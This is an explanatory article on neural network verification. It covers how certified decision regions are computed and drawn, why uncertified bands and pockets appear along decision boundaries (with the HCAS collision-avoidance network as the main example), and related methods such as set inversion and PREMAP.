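# Uncertified gaps in certified decision regions: bands along decision boundaries and isolated pockets

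## What does it mean to certify a region of a classifier's input space?

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list. A certified decision region is a part of the classifier's input space (the set of all inputs it can receive) in which a computer program has proved that every input gets the same label. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. When a neural network has only two or three inputs, researchers can draw the proven regions on a map. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) does this for a network that recommends manoeuvres to an aircraft on a possible collision course. Parts of such a map stay white, and interpreting them requires knowing what the program tried to prove there and how it can fail.

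### Scores, margin and decision boundary

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If three classes score 2.0, 1.7 and 0.4, the classifier outputs the first class with a margin of 0.3. The distance the input must move to change the label depends on both the margin and how fast the scores change along the way.

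The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score, so the margin there is zero. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) defines it slightly more broadly, as the inputs where any two classes tie, but a tie between classes with lower scores doesn't change the label. An ordinary network's scores change continuously with the input, so any path between inputs with different labels must cross the decision boundary.

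For a proof about a whole region one fixes a class c in advance and follows its lead over the rest:

m_c(x) = (score of c at x) − (highest score of any other class at x)

m_c equals the margin where the classifier predicts c and is negative where another class scores higher. The label is therefore c throughout a region exactly when the smallest value of m_c over that region is above zero, so certifying the region means showing that one number is positive instead of checking infinitely many inputs.

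### How a verifier bounds the margin

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a given set. Finding the true minimum of the margin takes a lot of computation for all but small networks, so most verifiers compute a provable lower bound instead. They start from a set of inputs, often a box that allows each input feature a range of values, and work through the network one layer at a time. At each layer they compute an enclosure, a simple shape that contains every value the layer can produce from inputs in that set.

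A relaxation is a simpler set or function that encloses the network's true behaviour and takes less computation to bound. The enclosure usually also contains values the network can't produce. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a relaxation may add activations that no real input can produce, but it must never leave out one that a real input can. After the last layer, the enclosure gives a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is positive, the margin is positive for every real output, because the enclosure contains them all.

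A simple final comparison checks whether the lower bound on one class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score over a region. If it does, the label is constant there, which *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) states as a theorem. This test can fail even when the label is constant. For example, if the top class's score rises from 1 to 3 across a box while a rival's rises from 0.5 to 2, the two ranges overlap, but the top class stays at least 0.5 ahead everywhere if both scores rise steadily together. Verifiers can avoid this problem by bounding the difference between the scores directly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes the usual method, which adds a final layer to the network that subtracts each class's score from the expected class's score.

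A bound on the difference can still be too low. The distance between the bound a verifier computes and the true extreme value is its looseness, and a small invented case shows what looseness does:

| True minimum margin in the box | Computed lower bound | Looseness | Does the label change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no | certified |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | no | not certified |
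| −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.05 | yes | not certified |

The top two rows have the same network and the same box, in which the label never changes and the margin never falls below 0.2. The verifier in the top row proves that the label is constant, but the one in the middle row fails because its looseness is larger than the minimum margin. The bottom row has the tightest bound, but it correctly gets no certificate because some input in the box has a different label. The middle and bottom rows both have a bound of −0.1, so that number alone doesn't show whether the label changes within the box.

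Müller and colleagues give an example of the middle kind. Their network has two inputs and one output, and it assigns class 1 when the output is positive. At the input (0.2, 0.5) the output is about 0.0385. They took the box that extends 0.05 to either side of this point in each input. Every input in the box gets class 1, but a standard technique for analysing programs with loops bounded the output by an interval that contained zero, so it could not certify the box. Their own technique gave a narrower interval, entirely above zero, which did certify it.

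### Proved, refuted or unknown

A positive lower bound proves that every input in the box gets the same label, but a negative one is inconclusive. To disprove the claim, a verifier needs a counterexample, which is an input in the box that gets a different label. There are therefore three possible verdicts, which De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, write as 1 for proved, −1 for a counterexample found and 0 for inconclusive. The method they build on searches for a counterexample and also computes a bound. If it finds no counterexample and the bound isn't positive, it splits the problem into two smaller ones and tries again on each.

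Some verifiers report less than this. The program of Müller and colleagues returns "true" or "false", but the accompanying theorem guarantees only the "true" answers. A "false" means that the program found no proof, and does not establish that the label changes. The bound checker that George and colleagues describe returns "safe" or "unknown" and never searches for a counterexample.

Counterexamples are easy to check by running the network on the input in question, and the yearly competition for these tools relies on that. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that when two tools disagreed, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that claimed a violation and ran its counterexample through a reference copy of the network. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer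 lost 150, and "unknown" scored zero.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the statement or returns a counterexample. The enclosure method is sound because the computed set contains all the true outputs. It is not complete on its own because loose bounds can leave the verifier in a "don't know" state about a property that holds (*FAME*, 2026), as in the middle row of the table.

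Complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, the common kind that replace negative values with zero, and the best known methods can take time that grows exponentially with network size. Users therefore set a time limit, and De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban point out that a complete verifier with a time limit is in practice an incomplete one. The share of checks left undecided varies. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a limit of 45 seconds per query left 1% of the robustness checks undecided on two image datasets, and 5% on TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft.

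Even when a verification method is sound, the program that implements it can contain errors. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking its counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer and solved 3,164 instances. Agate, which its author calls an early implementation, gave 955 such answers. Most proofs also ignore rounding by treating the network as a function on exact real numbers. Computers round at every step, and George and colleagues warn that a guarantee about the exact function can fail for the network as it runs.

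### What "not certified" leaves open

A map of certified regions usually has one colour per label and white for everything else, so refuted boxes and undecided boxes look alike. In the competition results, the mix of the two varied between benchmarks. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, which uses small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, three tools settled all 186 statements, proving 139 and refuting 47, so every unproved statement was false. On a benchmark of image classifiers for the CIFAR-100 dataset, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 statements, refuted 33 and left 40 undecided.

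Another tool, PyRAT, faced the same 200 statements about the same networks. It proved 88, refuted 31 and left 81 undecided. A map made from its answers would have 112 white cells where the other had 73, and not one label would differ between the two. The entry called SuperSimple proved none of the 200 and would have produced a blank sheet. (The people who propose a benchmark choose its statements, so these proportions describe the benchmark and should not be read as typical of networks in general.)

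The white area also depends on how the network computes its scores. Leino notes that two networks can agree on the label of every input, and so have the same decision boundary, while their scores differ. Because a verifier works with the scores, it may certify a region for one network and fail to certify it for the other.

### Certificates for regions and certificates for points

The word "certified" covers two kinds of statement. A region certificate is a proof that every input in a box of input space gets the same label, while a point certificate is a proof that every input within a fixed distance ε of a point gets that point's label. The same calculation can prove both, because if distance means the largest change in any single coordinate, the inputs within ε of a point form a box centred on it. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) therefore treats boxes as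 the general case, which includes both cubes around data points and regions not tied to any particular data point.

Region certificates and point certificates can give different but correct maps of the same classifier. With a region certificate, one colours the whole certified box, while with a point certificate one colours only the point, to show that every input within a distance ε of it gets the same label. Suppose a classifier has a single input and its label changes at 0.50. If a verifier certifies the box from 0.40 to 0.49, the input 0.48 is coloured on the map of region certificates. If ε is 0.05, the same input must be white on the map of point certificates, because the inputs within ε of it run from 0.43 to 0.53, across the change of label.

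White therefore means different things on the two kinds of map. On a map of region certificates, a white box is one where the verifier found no proof of a single label. A boundary may cross the box, or the whole box may have one label. On a map of point certificates, a white point is one where the verifier found no proof that the whole neighbourhood shares the point's label, and the point may be white only because a boundary runs nearby. Leino uses the term "certified regions" for sets of point certificates, so the term alone does not show which kind of map a reader is looking at. With a sound verifier, his certified regions always lie inside the truly robust ones, which consist of the points whose label is constant out to distance ε.

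Point certificates are the usual choice for images, where researchers test the neighbourhood of each picture in a dataset. Region certificates suit a collision-avoidance network better because it has few inputs and every combination of them describes a possible encounter, which the certificate should ideally cover.

### Constant is not the same as correct

Neither kind of certificate shows that the label is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A large patch of solid colour on the map of the aircraft network proves that the network recommends one manoeuvre across the whole patch, but that manoeuvre could be the one that causes the collision.

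Researchers who want a classifier to be both correct and robust have to measure both. The standard measure for image classifiers is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and with a certificate at the chosen ε. Calculating it requires a correct label for each test image from a source outside the network. For the aircraft network, the closest substitute for correct labels is the look-up table of recommended manoeuvres on which Müller and colleagues trained it.

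## How are certified regions and their gaps drawn?

### The collision-avoidance policy

The look-up table Müller and colleagues used for training comes from HorizontalCAS (HCAS), an open-source system that advises an aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Julian and Kochenderfer wrote HCAS because some of the official ACAS X collision-avoidance systems were still under development and not public (*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2019). HCAS has five advisories. "Clear of conflict" lets the aircraft fly straight or turn gently either way. "Weak left" and "weak right" call for a turn of 1 to 2 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" for 2 to 4.

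Julian and Kochenderfer described each encounter by the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. They fixed both aircraft's speeds and divided the other quantities into steps, which gave 21.8 million states. They then used dynamic programming to score every advisory in every state, penalizing near-collisions, alerts and reversals. HCAS issues the highest-scoring advisory, so the table of scores is itself a classifier.

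Tables like this take up too much memory for certified aircraft computers, so people train networks to imitate them. Julian and Kochenderfer trained 40 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of the remaining time. Together, the networks took up 442 kilobytes, compared with 40.6 megabytes for the table, and gave the table's advisory 97.9% of the time. Each network has three inputs, two for the intruder's position and one for its heading. If the heading stays within a narrow range, the two position inputs can serve as the axes of a map.

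### A network whose output is a fixpoint

Müller and colleagues trained a different kind of network on the HCAS table, a monotone operator equilibrium model or monDEQ. An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A monDEQ has a single layer that takes its own output back as input, and it works with the value at which that output stops changing, called the fixpoint. For an input x, the fixpoint z* satisfies

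z* = ReLU(W z* + U x + b)

where W, U and b hold the trained parameters. A last linear layer turns z* into scores. A constraint on the form of W guarantees that each input has exactly one fixpoint.

The two-input example from the previous section is a monDEQ with two hidden values. At the input (0.2, 0.5), the solver starts from (0, 0), and each step adds nine tenths of the current values to one tenth of what the layer computes from them. This gives (0.07, 0.03), then (0.102, 0.052), then (0.116, 0.066), and the values settle at (0.1231, 0.0846). The output is their difference, 0.0385. The HCAS network works the same way with 100 hidden values.

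A verifier for a monDEQ has to enclose the fixpoints of all the inputs in a box at once. CRAFT, Müller and colleagues' verifier, repeatedly applies the solver's step to a whole set of values. They prove that once a new enclosure lies entirely inside an earlier one, it contains every fixpoint for the box. CRAFT then takes further steps to shrink the enclosure and checks after each step whether the lower bound on the margin is positive.

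CRAFT can therefore fail on a box either because it never finds an enclosure that lies inside an earlier one, or because it finds one but never gets a positive bound. Müller and colleagues allowed at most 500 iterations in every experiment. CRAFT also ends early if the enclosure becomes enormous or the bound stops improving.

### The published map and its pocket

Müller and colleagues used domain splitting to certify as much of the HCAS network as possible. When they could not certify a box, they cut it into smaller boxes and tried each one. They certified 82.8% of what they call the relevant input region, leaving 17.2% uncertified.

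A two-panel figure in the 2023 version of their paper shows a small part of the result. The left panel shows the table's advisories for a relative heading of −90°, where the intruder flies from left to right at right angles to the aircraft's course. The right panel shows the network's certified regions for headings from −90.5° to −89.5°. White bands follow the decision boundaries, as the authors expected. They also report a "small unexpected pocket" of white surrounded by an area where the network provably recommends a strong right turn.

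The two panels cover different sets of inputs. The table has 41 heading values between −180° and 180°. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, and the closest values to −90° are −99° and −81°. The right panel's range would then include only one heading from the training data, −90°. At every other heading in that range, the network would be interpolating, so a feature of the right panel need not correspond to anything in the left one.

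Müller and colleagues do not report the box sizes or when the splitting stopped. Their appendix lists verification settings for each image classifier but has no row for HCAS, and they refer readers to their published code for full details. They do not give the pocket's position or size, so it could be a single box of the smallest size they allowed or a cluster of many. They also do not say which remaining time and previous advisory the network was for, or how often it agrees with the table.

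They also report no follow-up on the pocket. They searched for counterexamples for the image classifiers, but they mention no such search for HCAS and no attempt with smaller boxes or another verifier. They call the decisions in the pocket "non-certifiable", which is a stronger claim than they established. The pocket may contain inputs with another label, or only strong-right inputs for which CRAFT's bound was too loose.

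### Tiling a plane and colouring the tiles

Anyone with a verifier can draw this kind of map by choosing a plane through the input space, covering it with tiles, trying to certify a single label for each tile, and colouring the certified tiles by label.

For HCAS the two position inputs are the obvious plane. An image classifier may have hundreds of inputs, and two pixels would make a dull map, so researchers often use the plane through three images. If the images are a, b and c, the point with map coordinates (s, t) stands for the input

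x = a + s(b − a) + t(c − a)

The three images lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the points between them are blends of these images. The blending formula is linear, so one can put it in front of the classifier as an extra layer. The combined network takes only s and t as inputs, so a verifier can treat a rectangle on the map as an ordinary input box.

The tiles can form a fixed grid, like the 74.1 million cells Julian and Kochenderfer used for their safety proof. They divided the heading into 360 one-degree segments and made the position cells smaller near the region where there is a risk of collision. For every cell, advisory and network, they used the verifier ReluVal to check whether the network could give that advisory anywhere in the cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. A cell with only one possible advisory has a region certificate. Each degree of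 heading has about 206,000 position cells on average, so a map of one degree would be quite detailed. Smaller cells give tighter bounds, but there are more of them to check.

Domain splitting starts with large boxes and cuts only those that fail. In an invented example with one input between 0 and 1, the label changes at 0.30 and the verifier certifies every box that has a single label:

| Round | Boxes tried | Certified | Not certified |
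|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | none | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5; 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.25; 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.375; 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.375 |

If the procedure stops here, the map has three coloured tiles of different sizes and one white tile. Seven more rounds would shrink the white tile to 1/1,024 of the range, for a total of 21 attempts, whereas a fixed grid that fine would need 1,024 attempts. The white area on such a map depends on when the procedure stops, so the missing limits for the HCAS map matter.

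To certify a tile, one can run the network on its centre, take the resulting label as c, and try to prove that m_c is positive throughout the tile. Proving a different property gives a different map. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that divided part of an ACAS Xu table into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes, with edges at the table's grid values. The study used a fast verifier to try to prove, for each box, that the advisories the network could give were consistent with the table's, then ran two slower solvers on the boxes left undecided.

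A map of those results could have gaps in quite different places. A box that a decision boundary crosses could pass if the table contains both advisories there, while a box where the network gives one wrong advisory throughout would fail. For each failed box, the system in that study stored the table's entries and used them instead of the network's output.

### From a slice to a slab

A slice is a two-dimensional cut through input space, with the other inputs held fixed. A slab is a slice with thickness, in which the other inputs may vary over a small range. The right panel of the HCAS figure shows a slab one degree thick.

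A certificate on a slice at exactly −90° would be of little use to a pilot, because no real intruder holds exactly that heading. A certificate on the slab covers every heading from −90.5° to −89.5°, but it's harder to obtain. Suppose the boundary between two advisories lies 10,000 feet ahead of the aircraft at −90° and moves 400 feet farther away for each additional degree. The boundary is a line on the slice, but across the slab it sweeps from 9,800 to 10,200 feet. At every position in between, the advisory depends on the heading, so no certificate for the full range of headings can cover any of those positions, however narrow the tiles are.

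Cutting the slab into ten layers of 0.1° narrows the strip to 40 feet within each layer. The ten layers must then be combined into one picture, but at 10,000 feet some have one advisory and some have the other. Colouring a position only if all the layers are certified for the same advisory brings back the 400-foot strip. Colouring it if any layer is certified makes it look certified for the whole slab, even when the proofs cover only some of the layers. Müller and colleagues do not say whether their splitting also cut the heading range or, if it did, how they combined the layers.

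A slab can also have a white pocket where a slice has none. If the advisory changes within a small area at −89.6° but stays the same in and around that area at −90°, a map of the slice at −90° will be solid colour there.

### From tiles to a grid of points

A map of point certificates usually shows a grid of points, each drawn as one coloured or white pixel. The spacing of the points and ε determine how much of the coloured area is certified. If the points are 100 feet apart and ε is 50 feet, the boxes around neighbouring points just touch, so a block of pixels in one colour is fully certified, as a tile would be. If ε is 20 feet, the boxes cover only 40 feet of every 100 in each direction, or 16% of the area, but the picture looks just as full.

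The boxes also extend into the inputs that the map does not show. For HCAS, a point certificate allows the heading to vary along with the position, which requires choosing how many degrees count as much as a foot. For an image classifier, it allows every pixel to vary. A map of point certificates on a slice therefore covers a slab extending ε on either side of the slice. A decision boundary that runs close to the slice without crossing it can leave white pixels on the map, even though every input in that part of the slice has the same label.

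Julian and Kochenderfer combined the two approaches when they accounted for sensor error. They expanded each cell outward by 5% of the intruder's distance, so that a result for the cell would also hold for inputs with small measurement errors. ReluVal then took about a hundred times as long, and many of the enlarged cells allowed both strong left and strong right.

Many pictures of classifiers involve no certificates. Julian and Kochenderfer's pictures of the HCAS policy show the advisory the network gives at each pixel's position. Christensen and colleagues check their HCAS networks at all 53,792 grid points of each subtable, and they note that this establishes agreement with the table only at those points, whereas the older study's boxes cover continuous regions. A picture made from such checks has no white areas, because a network always gives some output. It looks more complete than a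 certified map, but it doesn't rule out a different label between neighbouring points.

### Misreading the map

Two patches of one colour that look separate may belong to the same region. A flat cut through both arms of a horseshoe shows two separate pieces, although the arms join farther round. In the same way, two strong-right patches in the slice at −90° may merge into one in the slice at −60°. The choice of coordinates can also split a region. If the horizontal axis shows the intruder's bearing, −180° and 180° are at opposite edges of the map although both mean directly behind, so an area behind the aircraft appears as two patches. The two values are also different inputs to the network, and Christensen and colleagues think this jump is a likely reason why their HCAS networks make more errors than the networks they trained for vertical manoeuvres.

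A pocket may also be a cross-section of a larger uncertified area. If that area runs through the input space like a tunnel, with the heading changing along its length, a map at one heading shows only a small spot. The tunnel may reach a decision boundary at another heading, which would make the pocket part of the white band along that boundary. The certified strong-right area surrounds the HCAS pocket within a slab one degree thick, but it is unknown whether it also does so at other headings.

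A series of maps at successive headings would show this. Julian and Kochenderfer used a more compact method for a related problem. To show on a flat plot which three-dimensional cells an encounter could reach, they coloured each position by the number of headings reachable there. One could similarly colour a certified map by the number of uncertified heading segments at each position. This would distinguish a tunnel along the heading axis from a gap at a single heading, though the count would not show which headings are uncertified.

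The size of an area on the map is also a poor guide to how often encounters between aircraft fall within it. The 82.8% that Müller and colleagues report is a share of an input region, presumably by volume, and encounters are not spread evenly over that region. The published map shows only one degree of heading, so readers can't use the 82.8% to predict how much of the map will be white.

The HCAS table extends to a distance of 50,000 feet. On a circular map drawn to scale, the area within 5,000 feet of the aircraft takes up 1% of the map, and the 500-foot circle that Julian and Kochenderfer use to define a near-collision takes up 0.01%. A tiny white spot near the centre could matter more than a broad white band at the edge, but it might not matter at all if intruders never get that close. For their own networks and a restricted model of how the aircraft move, Julian and Kochenderfer proved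 that the intruder never comes closer than 1,046 feet. Under those assumptions, a white pocket inside that distance would cover only encounters that never happen.

The mismatch is greater for images. A plane through three photographs may contain no other image that a camera would produce, so a map that is 30% white does not show how many images in a dataset lack a certificate.

### Exact drawings

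Drawing with tiles always leaves white gaps, but for many networks one can calculate the decision boundary on a slice exactly. A network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into flat-sided pieces and every score within a piece is a linear function of the input plus a constant. On a two-dimensional slice, the points in a piece where two classes tie usually form a straight line. To draw the boundary, one finds all the pieces and solves one equation in each.

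The small monDEQ of Müller and colleagues shows how this works. Where both hidden values are positive, the ReLU changes nothing and the fixpoint equation is an ordinary system of linear equations. Solving it gives

output = (10x₁ − 2x₂) / 26

At (0.2, 0.5) this equals 1/26, or 0.0385, as before. The output is zero where x₂ = 5x₁, so this line is the decision boundary in that piece. When x₂ is 0.5, the label changes at x₁ = 0.1. The formula also shows that the output's exact minimum over the box CRAFT certified is 0.015, at the corner (0.15, 0.55).

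*SplineCam* (2023) describes its method as the first provably exact one for computing how a piecewise-linear network divides its input space. The method can also produce inputs that provably lie on the decision boundary. Most of the computation can run on graphics processors, which makes the method feasible for industrial-scale networks. It is usually applied to a bounded two-dimensional slice of the input space, according to *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024). In that paper's example, three training images define the plane, and red lines mark the boundary between two classes.

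An exact drawing shows whether a white tile contains an island on the drawn slice, meaning a small region that the classifier labels differently from its surroundings. An island would appear as a small closed curve of decision boundary, and an area of the slice with no boundary contains no island. But the drawing covers only that slice. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* leaves the efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices to future work, and a stack of exact slices at headings of −90.2°, −90.1° and −90.0° would still leave the headings between them unchecked.

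A monDEQ with ReLU units is also piecewise linear, so an exact drawing of the HCAS network is possible in principle, but Müller and colleagues do not give one. Finding an island inside the white pocket in an exact slice would settle what the pocket is, but finding none would settle it only for that heading.

### Maps made by projecting data

A slice shows few real data points. To see a whole dataset together with the classifier's labels, researchers use a different picture, often called a decision boundary map. They first use a dimension-reduction method to place every data point on a plane, with similar points close together where possible. They then build a function that maps any position on the plane back to a full input. Finally, they run the classifier on the input for each pixel and colour the pixel by the label.

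The inputs behind such a map generally form a curved surface in the input space. The map stretches some parts of this surface and compresses others, so readers cannot measure distances to the boundary on it. Two neighbouring pixels may stand for inputs that are far apart, so a small patch of another colour may come from a jump in the projection rather than an isolated decision region. The data points generally lie somewhat off the surface, so a point can sit on a red pixel although the classifier labels it blue.

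Like other pictures of evaluated points, these maps have no white gaps. They can still show which classes lie near each other in the data, which a slice through three images may miss. If the function from pixels to inputs is a neural network, one can put it in front of the classifier and certify the combined network tile by tile, as with the plane through three images. The certificates would then cover only inputs on the curved surface, and most of the data points that the map was meant to show lie off it.

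## Why would even a perfect verifier leave a band along the decision boundary?

A verifier that computed the exact minimum of m_c over every box would still leave white tiles on its map of region certificates. A box that the decision boundary crosses contains inputs with different labels, so the claim that the whole box has one label is false, and no sound verifier can prove it. This verifier would certify every other box, so the white band would be about one box wide, and smaller boxes would make it thinner.

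### Counting the white boxes

Suppose there are d inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, so that the input space is a unit cube. Cutting each side into k equal parts gives k^d boxes. If the boundary is flat, parallel to one face of the cube and not exactly on a grid plane, it passes through a single layer of boxes. That layer contains k^(d−1) boxes, so the white share of the cube is

k^(d−1) / k^d = 1/k

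With three inputs, as in HCAS, and 100 boxes per side, 10,000 of the 1,000,000 boxes, or 1%, are white. Doubling the boxes per side to 200 halves the white share to 0.5% but quadruples the number of white boxes to 40,000.

A tilted boundary crosses more boxes. We can bound the number by grouping the boxes into columns along the input that affects the margin most. Moving one box width along any of the other d − 1 inputs shifts the boundary by at most one box height. Across the width of a column, the boundary therefore rises or falls by at most d − 1 box heights and crosses at most d boxes. This makes the white share at most d/k, or 3% in the example. A curved boundary is nearly flat inside a small enough box, so its white share also shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

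Müller and colleagues left 17.2% of their input region uncertified, and geometry alone could account for that. HCAS has five advisories, which four flat boundaries running across the whole cube could separate. With k boxes along each edge, exact bounds would then leave about 4/k of the cube uncertified if all four boundaries were parallel to faces, and at most 12/k if they were tilted. A share of 17.2% would require only coarse boxes, with k between about 23 and 70. Without the box sizes, we can't tell how much of the 17.2% comes from geometry and how much from loose bounds.

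Domain splitting leaves the same share uncertified as a fixed grid but takes fewer attempts. If each round halves all three sides of every uncertified box, seven rounds give 128 parts per side. For a flat boundary parallel to a face, this takes 43,689 attempts, while a fixed grid that fine has 2,097,152 boxes, each needing one attempt. Both methods leave 16,384 boxes uncertified.

### Why the count fails for images

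An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, each of them an input. Cutting each pixel's range in half gives 2^784 boxes, a number with 237 digits. Half of them would be white even if the boundary were parallel to a face. For a tilted boundary, the upper limit on the white share, d/k, is 392, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1. Lowering that limit to 1% would require dividing each side into 78,400 parts.

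Domain splitting doesn't solve this. It reduces the number of attempts from roughly k^d to a multiple of k^(d−1), which is a large reduction with three inputs but a negligible one with 784. If the label depends on only a few inputs, splitting only those takes far fewer attempts. Image classifiers generally respond to many pixels, so most pixels would still have to be split.

A box with a given side also spans a greater distance as the number of input variables, d, grows, because its diagonal is √d times its side. With three variables, a box of side 0.01 has a diagonal of 0.017, so every point in a white box is close to the boundary. With 784 variables, the diagonal is 0.28, and a white box can contain points far from any change of label.

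### A band that no computation removes

Point certificates need no grid, but they leave a band too, for a different reason.

To certify an input x, a verifier must prove that every input within ε of x has the same label as x. If x is less than ε from the decision boundary, some inputs just across the boundary are also within ε of x and have a different label, so no sound verifier will certify x. If x is farther than ε from the boundary, every input within ε has x's label, and a perfect verifier certifies x. The white area on a perfect map of point certificates is therefore a band that extends ε to each side of the boundary.

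More computing power makes no difference to this band, because every input in it really does have a differently labelled neighbour within ε. The only ways to narrow it are to change the network or to choose a smaller ε, which means proving a weaker claim. The table compares the two kinds of map for a cube with three inputs and one flat boundary parallel to a face, again with exact bounds:

| Boxes or points per side | Total number | White with region certificates | White with point certificates, ε = 0.05 |
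|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

With region certificates, every input off the boundary gets a colour once the boxes around it are small enough, but a coloured input isn't necessarily robust. An aircraft 10 feet from the line between "strong left" and "strong right" may sit in a certified box, yet a sensor error of 20 feet could reverse the advice.

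The two kinds of map differ most where a region is narrow. Suppose a strip of width 0.08 has a different label from the regions on either side, and ε is 0.05. Every input in the strip is within 0.04 of one of its edges, so the whole strip is white on the map of point certificates. With boxes of side 0.01, at least seven-eighths of the strip would be certified.

The band's width also depends on how one measures distance. If ε limits the change in each pixel separately, changing all 784 pixels by ε moves the image a straight-line distance of 28ε, because 28 is the square root of 784. A boundary that depends equally on every pixel would have a band extending 28ε to each side in straight-line distance.

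### Set inversion

The method of covering a region with boxes and accepting a band of undecided ones is older than neural network verification. Jaulin and Walter (1993), in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, used it to fit mathematical models to measurements. They wanted every set of parameter values for which the model's output agreed with the data to within known error limits, rather than the single best set.

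They treated this as set inversion, which means finding the set X of all inputs that a function f sends into a set Y of acceptable outputs. Their algorithm, SIVIA, starts with one large box of parameter values and computes a second box that encloses everything f can produce from it. If the enclosure lies inside Y, the whole parameter box belongs to X. If the enclosure and Y don't overlap, the whole parameter box lies outside X. SIVIA splits any other box until each piece is settled or no wider than a user-chosen tolerance, and lists the unsettled pieces as indeterminate.

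For a classifier, f is m_c and Y is the set of positive numbers, so X is the region with label c. The boxes proved inside X are the coloured tiles for that label. A box proved outside X contains no input labelled c, but the proof does not show which other labels occur there. The indeterminate boxes form the band. Together, the inside boxes cover part or all of X, and adding the indeterminate boxes gives a region that contains all of X.

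*Set Inversion via Interval-Analysis for Nonlinear Bounded-Error Estimation* (Jaulin and Walter, 1993) also proves that, under mild conditions, both the smaller and the larger region converge to the true one as the tolerance goes to zero. One condition is that the enclosure of f's outputs shrinks to a point when the input box does. An enclosure can therefore be loose on large boxes and still give the right region in the limit.

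Jaulin and Walter presented this guarantee as the advantage over random sampling and grid searches, which can always miss a very small part of the parameter space. They also reported that computing time grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and they considered problems with fewer than ten parameters realistic. Engineers later used set inversion for robot localization and robust control, according to *Thick set inversion*.

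### From boxes to slanted pieces

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps to them. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) encloses the preimage between an inner and an outer approximation, as SIVIA does, but builds these from polytopes, flat-sided shapes whose sides can be slanted. A box crossed by the boundary therefore no longer has to stay entirely white.

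For each box, the method computes two linear functions of the input that bound the first class's score minus the second's, one from below and one from above. The first class provably scores higher than the second where the lower bound is positive, and lower where the upper bound is negative. Each bound can change sign inside the box, along a straight line or, with more than two inputs, a flat surface, so the proof can cover part of a box.

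The running example is a network that assigns positions in a two-by-two square to four parking lots, one in each quarter. The first attempt treats the whole square as one box. For lot 1 against lot 2, the lower function is −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98 and the upper function is −12.23x₁ − x₂ + 15.18. Along the bottom edge, where x₂ is 0, lot 1 provably scores higher than lot 2 up to x₁ = 0.72 and provably scores lower beyond x₁ = 1.24. The true boundary is near x₁ = 1. A verifier that could only accept or reject the whole box would have certified nothing in this attempt, since the square contains all four labels.

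PREMAP splits the domain to narrow the gap. It tries a cut along each input and keeps the one that improves the approximation most, which avoids the 2^d boxes from halving every side. Zhang and colleagues measure the result by coverage, the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage. Coverage is at most 1 for an inner approximation and at least 1 for an outer one. They estimate the true volume by random sampling, so coverage is also an estimate, although the approximations are proven.

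The parking and VCAS rows in the following table are averages over several cases. VCAS is Julian and Kochenderfer's counterpart to HCAS for vertical manoeuvres. The bottom three rows are for controllers for simulated tasks, each with the largest input region that Zhang and colleagues tried.

| Network | Inputs | Inner coverage | Outer coverage | Inner pieces | Outer pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
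| Parking | 2 | 0.945 | 1.081 | 4 | 4 |
| VCAS | 4 (one fixed) | 0.908 | 1.041 | 15 | 1 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 0.755 | 1.246 | 66 | 22 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 0.751 | 1.249 | 97 | 90 |
| Joining another aircraft in flight | 8 | 0.750 | 1.244 | 677 | 43 |

For parking, the volume between the two approximations is about 14% of the true region's volume. The size of this gap mainly reflects when the program stopped. Zhang and colleagues set targets of 0.90 and 1.10 for parking and VCAS, and 0.75 and 1.25 for the controllers, and the program stopped soon after reaching them. For the network that guides an aircraft to join another, the number of pieces rises steeply as the target approaches 1.

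The controllers can have lower coverage without having much thicker bands. In many dimensions, most of a region's volume lies near its surface, so even a thin band takes up a large share. Suppose the inner approximation is a scaled-down copy of the true region. With two inputs, a coverage of 0.945 means that each side is 2.8% shorter, while with eight inputs, a coverage of 0.75 means that each side is 3.5% shorter.

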